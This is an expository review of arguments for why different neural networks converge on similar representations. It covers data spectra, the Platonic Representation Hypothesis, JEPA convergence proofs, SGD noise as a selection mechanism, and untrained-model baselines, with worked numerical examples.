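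Trained models show a similar effect of sample size. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text-embedding models (which turn a piece of text into a single vector) represent common English words. The more frequent a word was, the more similar its neighbours were across models. The results suggested that the noise in a word's representation falls as the inverse square root of its frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the noise.

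With one-hot encoding, a word's frequency is also its eigenvalue, so the second premise predicts that models will agree better on frequent words. But Bangachev and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that a model has fewer examples of a rare word to learn from. Their explanation doesn't require models to learn words in a particular order. It also fits better with the use of optimizers such as Adam, since sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves the weights for rare and common words equally fast.

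### Rotating a dataset

The main objection is that datasets can share a spectrum without sharing modes, since rotating a dataset changes its modes but not its eigenvalues. Similar power laws across natural datasets are therefore not evidence for the first premise, which requires the datasets to have the same matrix.

The two-pixel photographs show that two models can have a CKA of 0 even when they train on data with identical spectra and both learn the largest mode first. Turning the four points by 90 degrees makes the rows of the covariance matrix (5, −3) and (−3, 5). The spectrum is still 8 and 2, but the mode with variance 8 is now contrast instead of brightness. Suppose that one model learns the largest mode of the original set, another learns the largest mode of the turned set, and both then process the original photographs. The first model groups A with B and C with D, because the photographs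 in each pair are equally bright. The second groups A with C and B with D, and the CKA between the two models is exactly 0.

Larger models agree more, but only because each comes closer to a complete copy of its input, and the power law plays no part in this. If two datasets have d features and the same spectrum but randomly oriented modes, and a model trained on each learns n modes, the CKA between the models averages about n/d on test inputs that vary equally in all directions. With 784 pixels, that is 0.01 for 10 modes and 0.5 for 392.

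The objection is about which differences between inputs have the most variance, not just about the choice of coordinates. Rotation preserves similarities, so if the second model's test photographs were rotated along with its training data, it would group them exactly as the first model does. But two datasets can also differ in which features vary most. For example, suppose four scenes show a dog or a car, by day or at night. In photographs of them, lighting might have a variance of 8 and subject a variance of 2. In the captions it might be the reverse, because people write about subjects more than about lighting. The two datasets would have the same spectrum and the same modes, but the modes would be ranked differently. If each model learned only the largest mode of its own dataset, their CKA would be 0, and if each learned both modes, it would be 32/68, or 0.47.

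Levi and Oz point out that the covariance matrix ignores the spatial information in images. They consider this generality a strength because it makes their analysis easy to extend to text and audio. Their random-matrix model uses a diagonal covariance matrix, so it also leaves out the modes, which two models would have to share for their representations to converge.

### What second-order statistics leave out

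Another objection is that second-order statistics may explain the loss without explaining why representations are useful. The random-feature model of Maloney, Roberts and Sully produces a scaling law although its features are random mixtures that never improve during training. If a distribution had the power-law spectrum of natural data but no deeper structure, the loss of ever larger models trained on it would still fall as the scaling law predicts, but there would be no reason to expect these models to develop abilities like those of a model trained on real text. Even *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, which attributes scaling laws mainly to the data's spectrum, says that performance on particular tasks is hard to predict from the loss.

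A covariance matrix can leave out structure that a model could learn. Suppose a dataset has three features and four equally common inputs: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Every pair of features is uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, as it would for independent noise with unit variance. But the third feature is always the product of the first two. A model that learns this rule can predict each feature perfectly from the other two, although second-order statistics are no help in predicting any of them. If two models learned the rule and represented it in the same way, the covariance spectrum could not explain why.

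Natural images have a great deal of structure that Gaussian images with the same covariance lack. Two models trained on such Gaussian images could represent every mode similarly without representing edges or dogs. If models trained on real photographs represent dogs similarly, they must share something that the pixel covariance matrix doesn't contain.

Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the representations of many models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The sparse versions often agreed more closely between image and text models than the original vectors did. Covariance alone can't identify these features, since many dictionaries are compatible with the same covariance matrix. The result therefore suggests that models share structure beyond covariance, although sparse coding may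 also improve agreement by removing noise.

This objection limits the argument without refuting it. Networks seem to learn simple statistics such as covariances early in training and more complicated patterns later, so shared modes could still explain some of the coarse agreement that appears early. The argument could also apply to the covariance of a network's own features, which can depend on higher-order patterns in the input. But training produces those features, so assuming that two networks share them would assume the convergence the argument is supposed to explain.

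### Datasets from one world

The best reply to the rotation objection is that models are trained on data from the same world, not on randomly rotated photographs, so real datasets may share modes. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* gives some support for this. It reports that in several layers of one family of image classifiers, the main directions of the learned weights appear to be the same across natural-image datasets.

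Datasets of raw photographs are likely to share modes, because their modes are approximately waves whatever the exponent. Ruderman's woods and beaches had different values of α but would have nearly the same modes. The first premise can therefore be roughly right about the modes even where the spectra differ, which is the reverse of the rotated case. Two collections of English text with one-hot encoding also share modes, because they share a vocabulary.

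These shared modes reveal little about objects, however, because waves are the modes of any images whose statistics are the same at every position, including images of random clouds. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained networks given the same images can share some structure, but that this structure differs strongly from the dimensions of learned representations. Passing image statistics through an untrained network is therefore evidently not enough to produce what trained models have in common.

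Neither explanation extends to photographs and captions, which have no pixels or words in common. If the largest modes of each rank matched examples in the same order, it is probably because the same things in the world affect both. For example, a dog in front of the camera changes both the pixels and the caption. The power law would then describe how many modes there are to learn and how much each contributes, and the shared cause would explain why two models learn the same ones.

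## The argument that models converge on the shared causes of data

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues treats a photograph and its caption as two projections of one underlying reality. Vision models and language models both have to capture the statistics of that reality to do well on their own data, so they should come to represent the world alike as they improve. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as models see only their training data.

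The hypothesis is that all strong models represent the same inputs in similar ways, and that this shared representation is a statistical model of reality. A high similarity score supports the first claim much more directly than the second, because models could have similar representations for many reasons, including similar designs.

### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues expect the range of possible representations to narrow because of more tasks, more capacity and a bias towards simplicity.

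Each extra task a model has to perform rules out some representations. A model that only has to tell day from night can ignore whether a photograph shows a dog or a car, but one that also has to name the subject can't. Predicting the next word amounts to many tasks at once, because text covers many topics.

If there is a single best representation, greater capacity can help networks converge on it. Two small networks with different architectures may each find a different rough approximation, while two large ones can both get close. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even without an explicit penalty on complexity, although a large network could also fit the same data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues conjecture that this bias toward simple fits strengthens with size.

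None of this requires a power law. A smaller set of solutions can still contain representations that are very different from each other. The argument from simplicity also assumes that the same solutions are simple for different architectures.

### The evidence from 2024

Part of the original evidence came from 78 vision models, which Huh and colleagues tested on 19 classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and computed the neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models that solved more tasks were more alike.

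This comparison doesn't separate the effect of competence from the effect of training data. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different dataset, and many of those datasets consisted of artificial images. The weak models may have differed from each other because their training images had little in common. That would fit the idea of shared causes, but the data would then explain the trend, rather than the models' competence.

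The comparison between images and text used three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and several kinds of vision model. The better a language model predicted ordinary web text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. CLIP, which is trained to match images to captions, scored highest, but its scores fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models that were more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

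The trend appeared when they represented each caption by averaging a language model's activations over the whole caption, but they found no strong similarity when they used only the last token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis is about complete agreement, while the evidence is overlap between neighbours, a much weaker criterion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a re-examination in which the trends in global scores largely disappeared.

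### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for one idealised kind of model, a contrastive learner. It receives two observations and has to decide whether they occurred close together in time or came from independent draws. If both cases are equally common, the correct odds are P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b)), where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The logarithm of this ratio is their pointwise mutual information, or PMI. The learner gives each observation a vector f, and does best when

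f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

Consider a world with only four events, each with probability 1/4. The table gives the probability of each pair among events that occur close together.

| | Sea | Sand | Road | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Sand | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Road | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Car | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

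Independent draws would give every pair a probability of 1/16. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI is therefore 1 for an event with itself, 0 for sea and sand, and −1 for sea and road. The learner places sea closer to sand than to road.

Suppose a camera and a writer record the same events. The derivation assumes that each kind of observation is one-to-one, so every event has exactly one photograph and one word. The table for photographs is then identical to the table for words, and so is the PMI kernel. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a contrastive vision model and a contrastive language model would have a CKA of 1 even though neither was trained on the other's data.

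The researchers tested this idea on colours. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours from CIFAR-10 and estimated how often two colours occur within four pixels of each other. They then computed the PMI and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI were close together. For language, they took two text models' vectors for sentences such as "This color is red", using 20 colour words. The arrangements from images and text both roughly matched a standard colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people.

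Colour is a favourable case for the argument because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface, so similar colours occur together almost automatically. The layouts are also compared by eye, after being rotated and scaled for the best fit. It is more surprising that text models, which are trained without images, produce a similar layout.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that PMI explains convergence in general. Different datasets and modalities may have different co-occurrence statistics. The derivation covers contrastive learners, whereas most language models predict the next token. Even for contrastive models such as CLIP, training adjusts the scale of the inner products, which changes the best solution.

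They also object that vectors with the required inner products may not exist. Suppose that in the four-event world, sea and sand co-occur with probability 1/8, and each co-occurs with itself with probability 3/32. The PMI is then 1 for the pair and 0.58 for each event with itself. The squared distance between the two vectors would have to be 0.58 + 0.58 − 2, which is impossible because it is negative. Adding a constant to the kernel doesn't change this distance. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if co-occurrence probabilities are smooth enough, but they accept that this condition is somewhat strict.

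### Pairs of features and pairs of events

Like the covariance matrix, the PMI kernel is built from pairwise statistics, so the Platonic account is closer to the power-law account than it may appear. But the covariance matrix pairs features within one observation, such as two pixels of a photograph, while the PMI kernel pairs whole observations.

Shuffling all the words in a large body of text leaves word frequencies unchanged, so the one-hot spectrum still follows Zipf's law. But neighbouring words become independent, so the PMI between different words is close to zero and a contrastive learner has almost nothing to learn. On the Platonic account, this power law is no reason to expect two models to represent meaning alike.

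The derivation also doesn't depend on the shape of the spectrum. In the four-event world, the kernel has eigenvalues of 3, 1 and 1, plus one that depends on the added constant, but the vision and language models would match equally well whatever the eigenvalues were. The shape matters when a model has too few dimensions to represent the whole kernel. Bangachev and colleagues note that real representations have at most about 4,096 dimensions, while the kernel may cover billions of data points, and they know of no evidence that so few dimensions are enough. If the kernel's eigenvalues followed a power law with α = 1/4, the top 4,096 would make up about 89% of their sum. With α = 0 and a billion data points, they would make up only about 42%.

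### A theorem for joint-embedding models

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, extend the mathematical case to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA trains an encoder on pairs of related inputs, called positive pairs, such as two captions of one photograph. The encoder learns to give both inputs nearly the same vector, while a second term in the loss stops it from giving every input the same vector. The theorem makes four assumptions:

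1. The world has a finite number of states, and each type of data shows every state in its own distinct way.
2. The positive pairs in each type of data link the same states with the same probabilities.
3. Training finds the best possible encoder for unlimited data.
4. That encoder is unique apart from rotation.

It follows that separately trained encoders for images, text or any other kind of data represent each state by the same vector, up to one rotation per encoder. Replacing states with photographs or captions only relabels them, so the encoders minimise the same loss and have the same solutions.

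Balestriero and LeCun prove the fourth assumption for JEPAs whose k outputs must be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best encoder then consists of leading eigenvectors of the table

K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z)p(z′))

where π is the probability that a positive pair links states z and z′, and p is the probability of a state. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves a related result, in which training a JEPA of this spectral kind amounts to a low-rank factorisation of a co-occurrence matrix. These models, too, depend on pairwise statistics.

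If the four-event table gives the probabilities of positive pairs, K is that table multiplied by 4. The largest eigenvalue of K is 1 and corresponds to a constant output, which the requirement of mean 0 excludes. The next largest is 1/2 and corresponds to the direction (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the coast from the road. An encoder with one output learns this direction, and the solution is unique except for its sign.

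With two outputs, the solution is not unique, because the direction that separates sea from sand and the one that separates road from car both have an eigenvalue of 1/4. A vision model could learn one while a text model learned the other, and no rotation would match their representations. The theorem therefore requires a gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next.

If the positive pairs differ between modalities, the possible mismatch grows with the difference between the two K tables and shrinks as the gap widens. The bound on this mismatch is informative only when the tables differ by less than about half the gap. If the eigenvalues of K followed i^−1.25, the gap after the 384th would be about two millionths, so the tables would have to match to about one part in a million. A power law therefore weakens this guarantee of convergence, as it did for the theorem about weight directions.

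A power law in the representations isn't necessary for agreement either. These encoders have flat spectra whatever the spectrum of the data, because every output has the same variance.

### When positive pairs never link different states

A more serious problem is that the optimal encoder may not be unique. Suppose that every positive pair shows the same state twice, so that sea is paired only with sea. Every encoder that meets the conditions on its outputs then has a loss of zero. A vision model could separate sea and sand from road and car, while a text model separated sea and road from sand and car. Both would be optimal, but the CKA between them would be 0.

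Pairs of captions from one photograph come close to this case, because they rarely link one photograph to another. With 29,000 photographs and a few hundred outputs, there are far more equally good directions than an encoder can use. Something else must relate the scenes, most likely neural networks' tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that training on finite data relies on such biases, so architecture is part of the explanation. The title of *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) identifies same-state pairs as the flaw in one such proof.

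### Good views and bad views

The theorem still suggests that convergence depends on the choice of positive pairs, which can be tested. Balestriero and LeCun call a pair a good view if it is two separate observations of the world, such as captions by two people. A bad view is two altered copies of one observation, such as two fragments of the same caption. These fragments share the writer's choice of words, which is not present in a photograph.

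In their model, the representation keeps the directions that alterations preserve best. Suppose a caption encoder has two outputs, and the correlation between two fragments of a caption is 0.9 and 0.6 along the two main directions of the scene and 0.8 along a direction of wording. The second output then encodes wording instead of the second scene direction, and no rotation can match it to anything in an image encoder.

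They argue that next-token prediction has much the same weakness. If h is the vector for the preceding text and w the vector for each possible token, the loss for the correct token y is

−h · w_y + log Σᵥ exp(h · wᵥ)

The first term pulls the vector for the text towards the one for its continuation, and the second stops all tokens from receiving high scores. This resembles a JEPA whose positive pairs are the beginning and continuation of one document, with the same author and style. The best solution is unique only up to an invertible linear map, which can rotate the vectors and also change the distances between them. Balestriero and LeCun present the consequence for language models as a prediction to test, because their result about bad views doesn't strictly cover next-token prediction.

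They first tested it on Flickr30k, where each photograph has five human-written captions. They trained the same text encoder in different ways and compared each version with an image encoder trained separately on the photographs. The neighbour score was 0.062 with good views, 0.047 with bad views and 0.042 with next-token prediction, compared with 0.01 by chance. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in sequence raised its score only to 0.043. Pairing captions therefore helped little unless the training objective used the pairing to bring them together.

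A video experiment gives more direct evidence that matching pairs matter. One image encoder learned from different frames of the same clip, and another learned from crops of a single frame. The first was more similar to text encoders. But DINOv2, which also trains on crops, was more similar to the second, with a neighbour score of 0.144 compared with 0.132 for the first. Two vision models can thus become more similar to each other by making pairs in the same way, without becoming more similar to text encoders.

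### Forty-two times fewer samples

For their largest experiments, Balestriero and LeCun used texts paired with up to 940 million web images. Each image had its original description from the web and two captions written by an image-captioning model. On the caption benchmark of Huh and colleagues, a text encoder with 109 million parameters trained on good views reached a neighbour score of 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million samples. The same encoder trained by next-token prediction needed 900 million samples, 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so next-token training used 14 times as many tokens.

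After 900 million samples, the good-view encoder scored 0.184. The best language model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154, despite having more than 600 times as many parameters and training on over 100 times as much text. The small encoder also scored higher on CKA. It had never processed an image, but its captions were written by a model whose vision component came from CLIP, so they contain information from training on matched images and text.

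Other results in the same paper suggest that the texts matter at least as much as the views. All scores in the table are with DINOv2 on the same benchmark.

| Training texts | Good views | Bad views |
|---|---|---|
| Web description and two machine captions, 50 million images | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two machine captions only, 50 million images | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| Web description, 2.24 million images | 0.060 | 0.055 |

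In the last row, the good views pair each description with a paraphrase by a language model that had no access to the image. Only the first row shows a large benefit from good views. The advantage over large language models therefore depends on captions from a model that had access to images. The headline score was also sensitive to the weight on the anti-collapse term. A run with a different weight scored only 0.121, and Balestriero and LeCun chose the weight for later runs after seeing this result. The average of all four runs is 0.168, still above every language model they tested.

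Agreement up to a rotation was only approximate. With a single rotation fitted on about 30,000 image–caption pairs, the large encoder ranked the correct caption first for about 48% of 1,000 test photographs. That is far above chance, but complete agreement would give nearly 100%.

### Why scale may not be the main lever

Balestriero and LeCun conclude that shared representations depend on the choice of positive pairs, not on scale alone. More data and parameters bring an encoder closer to the best solution for its own pairs, but if that solution devotes dimensions to wording, scale doesn't remove them. As the number of images grew from 0.41 million to 50.9 million, with the number of training samples fixed, the benchmark score stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 with bad views and rose from 0.090 to 0.115 with good views.

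This is better evidence that next-token prediction is inefficient than that it has a ceiling. The Qwen2.5 models' scores rose from 0.102 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.154 at 72 billion, although they barely improved between 7 and 32 billion. Huh and colleagues had already said that scale is sufficient for convergence but not necessarily efficient. The good-view encoders also improved with scale, so the disagreement is mainly about what scale can achieve without suitable pairs.

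The good views in these experiments came from training data that already indicated which texts described the same scene. People had grouped the Flickr30k captions by photograph, and a captioning model had generated most of the texts for the web images. The experiments show that this information helps models converge, but not that models will discover it from ordinary text.

### Shared attributes plus noise

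Bangachev and colleagues propose a different account of what models share. In their statistical model, published in May 2026, a representation of an input X has the form

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input has, such as "dog" or "outdoors". M gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A assigns each attribute a direction in the representation, and η is noise. Z is the same for every model, while M, A and η depend on architecture and training.

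Suppose the attribute directions are at right angles and each input has four attributes of equal strength. A photograph of a dog running on a beach and one of a dog sitting on a beach share three attributes, so their similarity is 0.75. A photograph of a bus parked in a street shares only "outdoors" with the running dog, so their similarity is 0.25. If another model gives the main subject 70% of the squared strength and each other attribute 10%, the similarities become 0.9 and 0.1. The two models have the same nearest neighbours but different distances, which would explain why neighbour scores show more agreement than global ones.

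This works only if the strengths don't vary too much. If one model gave nearly all the weight to lighting and another to the subject, even the neighbours would differ. Bangachev and colleagues prove that the number of shared attributes nearly determines an input's neighbours when the strengths lie within fixed limits, the noise is small, and the attribute directions overlap little.

In their model, more training data reduces the noise in representations, which makes them more accurate and therefore more similar. Consistent with this, they found that the similarity between two models tended to increase with the size of the smaller of their two training sets. Their earlier result that models' representations are more similar for frequent words also held when they compared only single-token words or only one part of speech. Subtracting each model's average vector increased similarity for every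 pair of models, which suggests that part of the difference between models is a simple bias.

The main evidence for shared attributes is the greater similarity of sparse features, but sparse autoencoders have known flaws, such as producing features that mix several concepts. The experiments were also limited to models of at most 4 billion parameters. The equation assumes the shared attributes without explaining where they come from. "Dog" could be a shared attribute because dogs are a distinct kind of thing in the world, or because people choose to photograph and write about them.

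### Information that only one modality contains

Photographs and text don't record the same facts, which is the clearest limit on any shared representation. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse. Their derivation doesn't apply in such cases, because it requires every observation to identify the underlying event exactly. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem has a similar restriction, which a caption doesn't meet because it describes only part of a photograph.

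Suppose that each caption in the four-event world contains only the word "coast" or "road". A text encoder can then learn the direction that separates these two, but not the directions that separate sea from sand or road from car. If an image encoder learns all three directions with equal variance, the CKA between the two encoders' representations is √(1/3), or about 0.58, regardless of model size. To allow for this, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker form of their hypothesis, in which the information shared by two kinds of data and each model's capacity limit how similar the representations can be.

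They tested the idea by using a language model to shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Longer descriptions produced representations more similar to those of the images, as expected if the information that text and images share limits how similar their representations can be. They limit their claim to systems that must perform well on many tasks. A model that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane might not converge, even though both learn from the same physical world.

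## The argument that architecture and training produce the convergence

Networks could also end up alike because people design and train them in similar ways. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical support for this view. It proves that, in an idealised model, the randomness of training makes the hidden layers of two networks match perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the spectrum or on any of the three pressures Huh and colleagues proposed.

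### Equal losses with different hidden layers

Suppose a network with one hidden layer reproduces the brightness and contrast of the two-pixel photographs. Its first layer multiplies brightness by a₁ and contrast by a₂, and its second layer divides by the same numbers. The output is correct for any nonzero a₁ and a₂. If both are 1, the hidden layer has variances of 8 and 2. If a₂ is 10 instead, the contrast variance rises to 200. The CKA between these two hidden layers is only 0.28, although the networks compute the same function.

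The same freedom exists in any linear network. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of neighbouring layers, replacing them with T⁻¹W₁ and W₂T leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix T. Only rotations and uniform rescalings preserve the relations between inputs, so almost all pairs of equally good solutions have representations that don't match. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, find that two-layer linear networks can compute similar functions with dissimilar representations, and dissimilar functions with similar representations. A low loss can't explain convergence by itself, so something else must select the matching solutions.

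### How noise in training selects a solution

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using a few randomly chosen examples at a time. At the best weights, the average slope of the loss is zero, but noise in the labels gives individual examples non-zero slopes, so the weights keep moving. This movement favours solutions where those slopes are small.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive the effect by comparing one step of size η with a continuous descent. The step moves the weights by −η∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the slope on the current example. A continuous descent ends up somewhere slightly different, because the slope changes along the way. To second order in η, the two agree if the continuous path descends

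ℓ + (η/4)‖∇ℓ‖²

instead of ℓ. The average of the squared slope ‖∇ℓ‖² is what Ziyin and Chuang call the entropy, by analogy with forces in physics that energy alone doesn't explain. Because all the best solutions have the same loss, this small penalty decides between them.

In the example, if the labels for brightness and contrast are equally noisy, the penalty is proportional to

10(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²) + 2(8a₁² + 2a₂²)

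The first term comes from the first layer's weights and is large when the multipliers are small. The second comes from the second layer's weights and is large when the multipliers are large. The minimum is at a₁² ≈ 0.79 and a₂² ≈ 1.58, which gives hidden variances of 6.3 and 3.2.

Suppose a second network receives photographs with the contrast magnified fourfold, but still has to output the original brightness and contrast. Contrast is now the largest mode of its inputs, with a variance of 32. The same calculation gives hidden variances of 12.6 and 6.3. Their ratio is still 2 to 1, so the CKA between the networks is exactly 1, even though the two modes rank in opposite orders in their training data.

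In this example, the weights that SGD favours are also the least sensitive to small random errors, because adding such errors to the weights raises the loss by an amount proportional to the same expression. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that networks robust to noise in their parameters have little freedom in how they represent a task.

### The proof for deep networks

Ziyin and Chuang extend the argument to an embedded deep linear network, which computes

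f(x) = M_out W_D … W₁ M_in Zx

Training changes only the weights W₁ to W_D. The fixed matrices M_in and M_out stand for the rest of a larger network, and Z turns the underlying input x into the form the network receives, such as an image or a caption. M_in, M_out and Z can be any invertible matrices. The labels are y = Vx + ε, where ε is noise independent of x. Two such networks can differ in depth, width, fixed matrices and starting weights, as long as each is wide enough to represent V.

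1. At every best solution, the whole product of matrices equals V, so the only remaining error is ε.
2. Transforming two neighbouring layers by T and T⁻¹ preserves the loss but changes their slopes. The penalty is smallest when the slopes of the two layers balance.
3. Because ε is independent of x, this balance makes the covariance of the hidden activations proportional to the covariance of the loss's slopes with respect to them.
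4. Combining the first and third steps determines the hidden activations, apart from rotation and overall scale:

h(x) = S^(1/2) E Σ^(−1/2) x

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of x, and Σ_ε is the covariance matrix of the noise. The strengths S and the directions E come from the singular value decomposition of Σ_ε^(1/2) V Σ^(1/2). The formula does not contain the fixed matrices or Z, and it is the same for every layer, so every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other.

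This is an odd picture of a deep network, because the middle layers only rotate their inputs. The match also doesn't depend on the spectrum. If the task is to reproduce inputs with a power-law spectrum and equal label noise, the hidden spectrum is a power law with half the exponent, but any other spectrum would give the same perfect agreement.

The theorem assumes that both networks learn the same labels for matched inputs. It explains why two networks that compute the same function would represent their inputs similarly, but not why a vision model and a language model would compute the same function. They would do so only if their data had shared causes or people gave both models the same task.

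### What breaks the match

Ziyin and Chuang list several conditions under which perfect agreement fails, and some are common in practice. One is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is standard in training large models. If weight decay alone selects the solution, the first network in the example has hidden variances of 8 and 2 and the second has 8 and 8, so their CKA is 0.86. With both penalties, the result lies between the two extremes.

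Changing the labels also breaks the match. Suppose both networks receive the original photographs, but the second has to output contrast magnified fourfold, with its noise magnified too. The hidden variances of brightness and contrast are then in the ratio 1 to 8 instead of 2 to 1, and the CKA falls to 0.55. Ziyin and Chuang describe this as a prediction that nobody has yet confirmed in experiments. The prediction matters for models that learn by predicting parts of their own data, such as language models, because changing the data also changes what they have to predict.

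Agreement is also imperfect if each dataset has features that the other lacks and the labels depend on them. The same is true if the remaining error depends on the input, as it generally would when a linear network is fit to a nonlinear target. The third step of the proof then fails.

The other conditions concern training. With infinitely small steps, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ never changes, so it keeps the value set by the starting weights. With small but finite steps, the selection is slow. Making the steps ten times smaller would require roughly a hundred times as many, because the penalty shrinks along with the step size. Training can also stall after the network has learned only some of the directions in V, or the loss may curve so steeply around the matching solution that steps of the chosen size can't settle there.

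### Experiments on small networks

Ziyin and colleagues trained two six-layer networks on MNIST digits, after multiplying the second network's images by a random matrix. Every pair of hidden layers matched almost perfectly, in both linear networks and networks with a nonlinear activation function. The hidden layers were much less similar to the pixels than to each other. However, both networks had learned the same ten digit labels, and grouping the images by digit would produce high agreement without any entropy effect.

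Their experiments on artificial data test the mechanism more directly. The inputs were random, and a separate "teacher" network labeled them. Agreement between the trained networks didn't depend on the number of examples per step, but it disappeared under strong weight decay, as the theory predicts. Agreement also followed the fall in entropy more closely than the fall in loss. These results are good evidence for the effect in two-layer networks, but they don't show how much the effect contributes to the similarity between large models.

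### Untrained language models

If architecture makes models alike, untrained networks should already be similar. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Versions with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Their neighbour score was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and training makes them less so.

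Random networks are alike largely because they pass on the structure of their inputs. Multiplying two vectors by a suitably scaled random matrix with p rows preserves their inner product to within about 1/√p of the product of their lengths. With 4,096 rows, the error is under 2%. Two layers with different random weights therefore both nearly preserve the similarities between inputs. Nonlinear units distort these similarities, but wide networks of the same design distort them in much the same way.

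*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) treats the inputs' similarity as a confounder and corrects CKA for it. After the correction, two random image networks scored far lower in similarity than a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. The 800 language problems also come from four benchmarks with different formats, so any two networks that merely separated long arithmetic questions from unfinished sentences would share some structure.

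The random baseline shows that a high raw score, uncorrected for chance similarity, is poor evidence of shared learning, but training can still give networks something new in common. For example, two untrained networks that copy their inputs might have a CKA of 1. If training replaces the copied structure in each with one learned mode that both share and one that is private, all with equal variance, the CKA falls to 0.5, although the networks now share something that neither had before. Trained vision models share different structure from untrained ones, which is some evidence of such learning.

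The comparison also depends on which layers are used. The trained language models had a CKA close to 0 at the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors, and 0.944 in the middle layers. The middle-layer figure is higher than the random models' average of 0.864, so comparing only middle layers could reverse the result. The baseline also doesn't directly contradict Huh and colleagues, because they claim that better trained models are more alike than worse ones.

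### Agreement where the models fail

A second result is harder to reconcile with convergence on an accurate model of the world. Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved (CKA of 0.897), than on easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.830). Two models with about 70 billion parameters showed nearly the same gap, at 0.901 and 0.839. Pairs of models were also more alike when both were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897).

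The proposed explanation involves attention, the operation that sets how much weight a transformer gives each token. Attention was more evenly spread on harder problems. A model that spreads its attention evenly roughly averages its input, which is much the same operation in any transformer, whatever it has learned. Small random weights also spread attention almost evenly, which could partly explain why untrained models are alike. However, the evidence is a moderate correlation in six models, and nobody tested whether changing the attention changes the similarity.

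The pattern also varied by subject. It was clear for science and misconceptions, but the gap for common sense was only 0.007. In mathematics it reversed, with CKA lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work similarly. Shared data could explain some of the agreement on misconceptions, since models can learn the same false belief from the same web pages.

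Similarity was also much greater while the models were processing a problem than after they had begun to settle on an answer. It fell from 0.875 in the layers before information about correctness became detectable to 0.274 in the layers after. This fits the view that models share a way of encoding text more than a way of reasoning about it. But every model in the study is a transformer trained on large amounts of text, so the study can't separate the effects of architecture and data.

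### Scientific models with the same architecture and different data

Models of atoms and molecules allow a better comparison, because researchers have trained the same architecture on different datasets and different architectures on the same dataset. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Its main score is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations.

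The most informative case involves eSEN and EquiformerV2, two architectures for predicting the energies of materials. On materials from the OMat24 dataset, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to EquiformerV2 models trained on the same dataset than to an eSEN model trained on MPTrj, another materials dataset. Similarly, a MACE model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the materials models, including one with almost the same architecture. Training data therefore mattered more than architecture on familiar kinds of input.

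When materials models processed large, unfamiliar molecules, they predicted energies poorly, and their representations clustered by architecture instead of training data. The representations became more alike overall but agreed less about which inputs were near neighbours. This resembles the language models' agreement on problems they couldn't solve. In both cases, architecture may determine most of the representation when training has taught the model little that is useful for the input.

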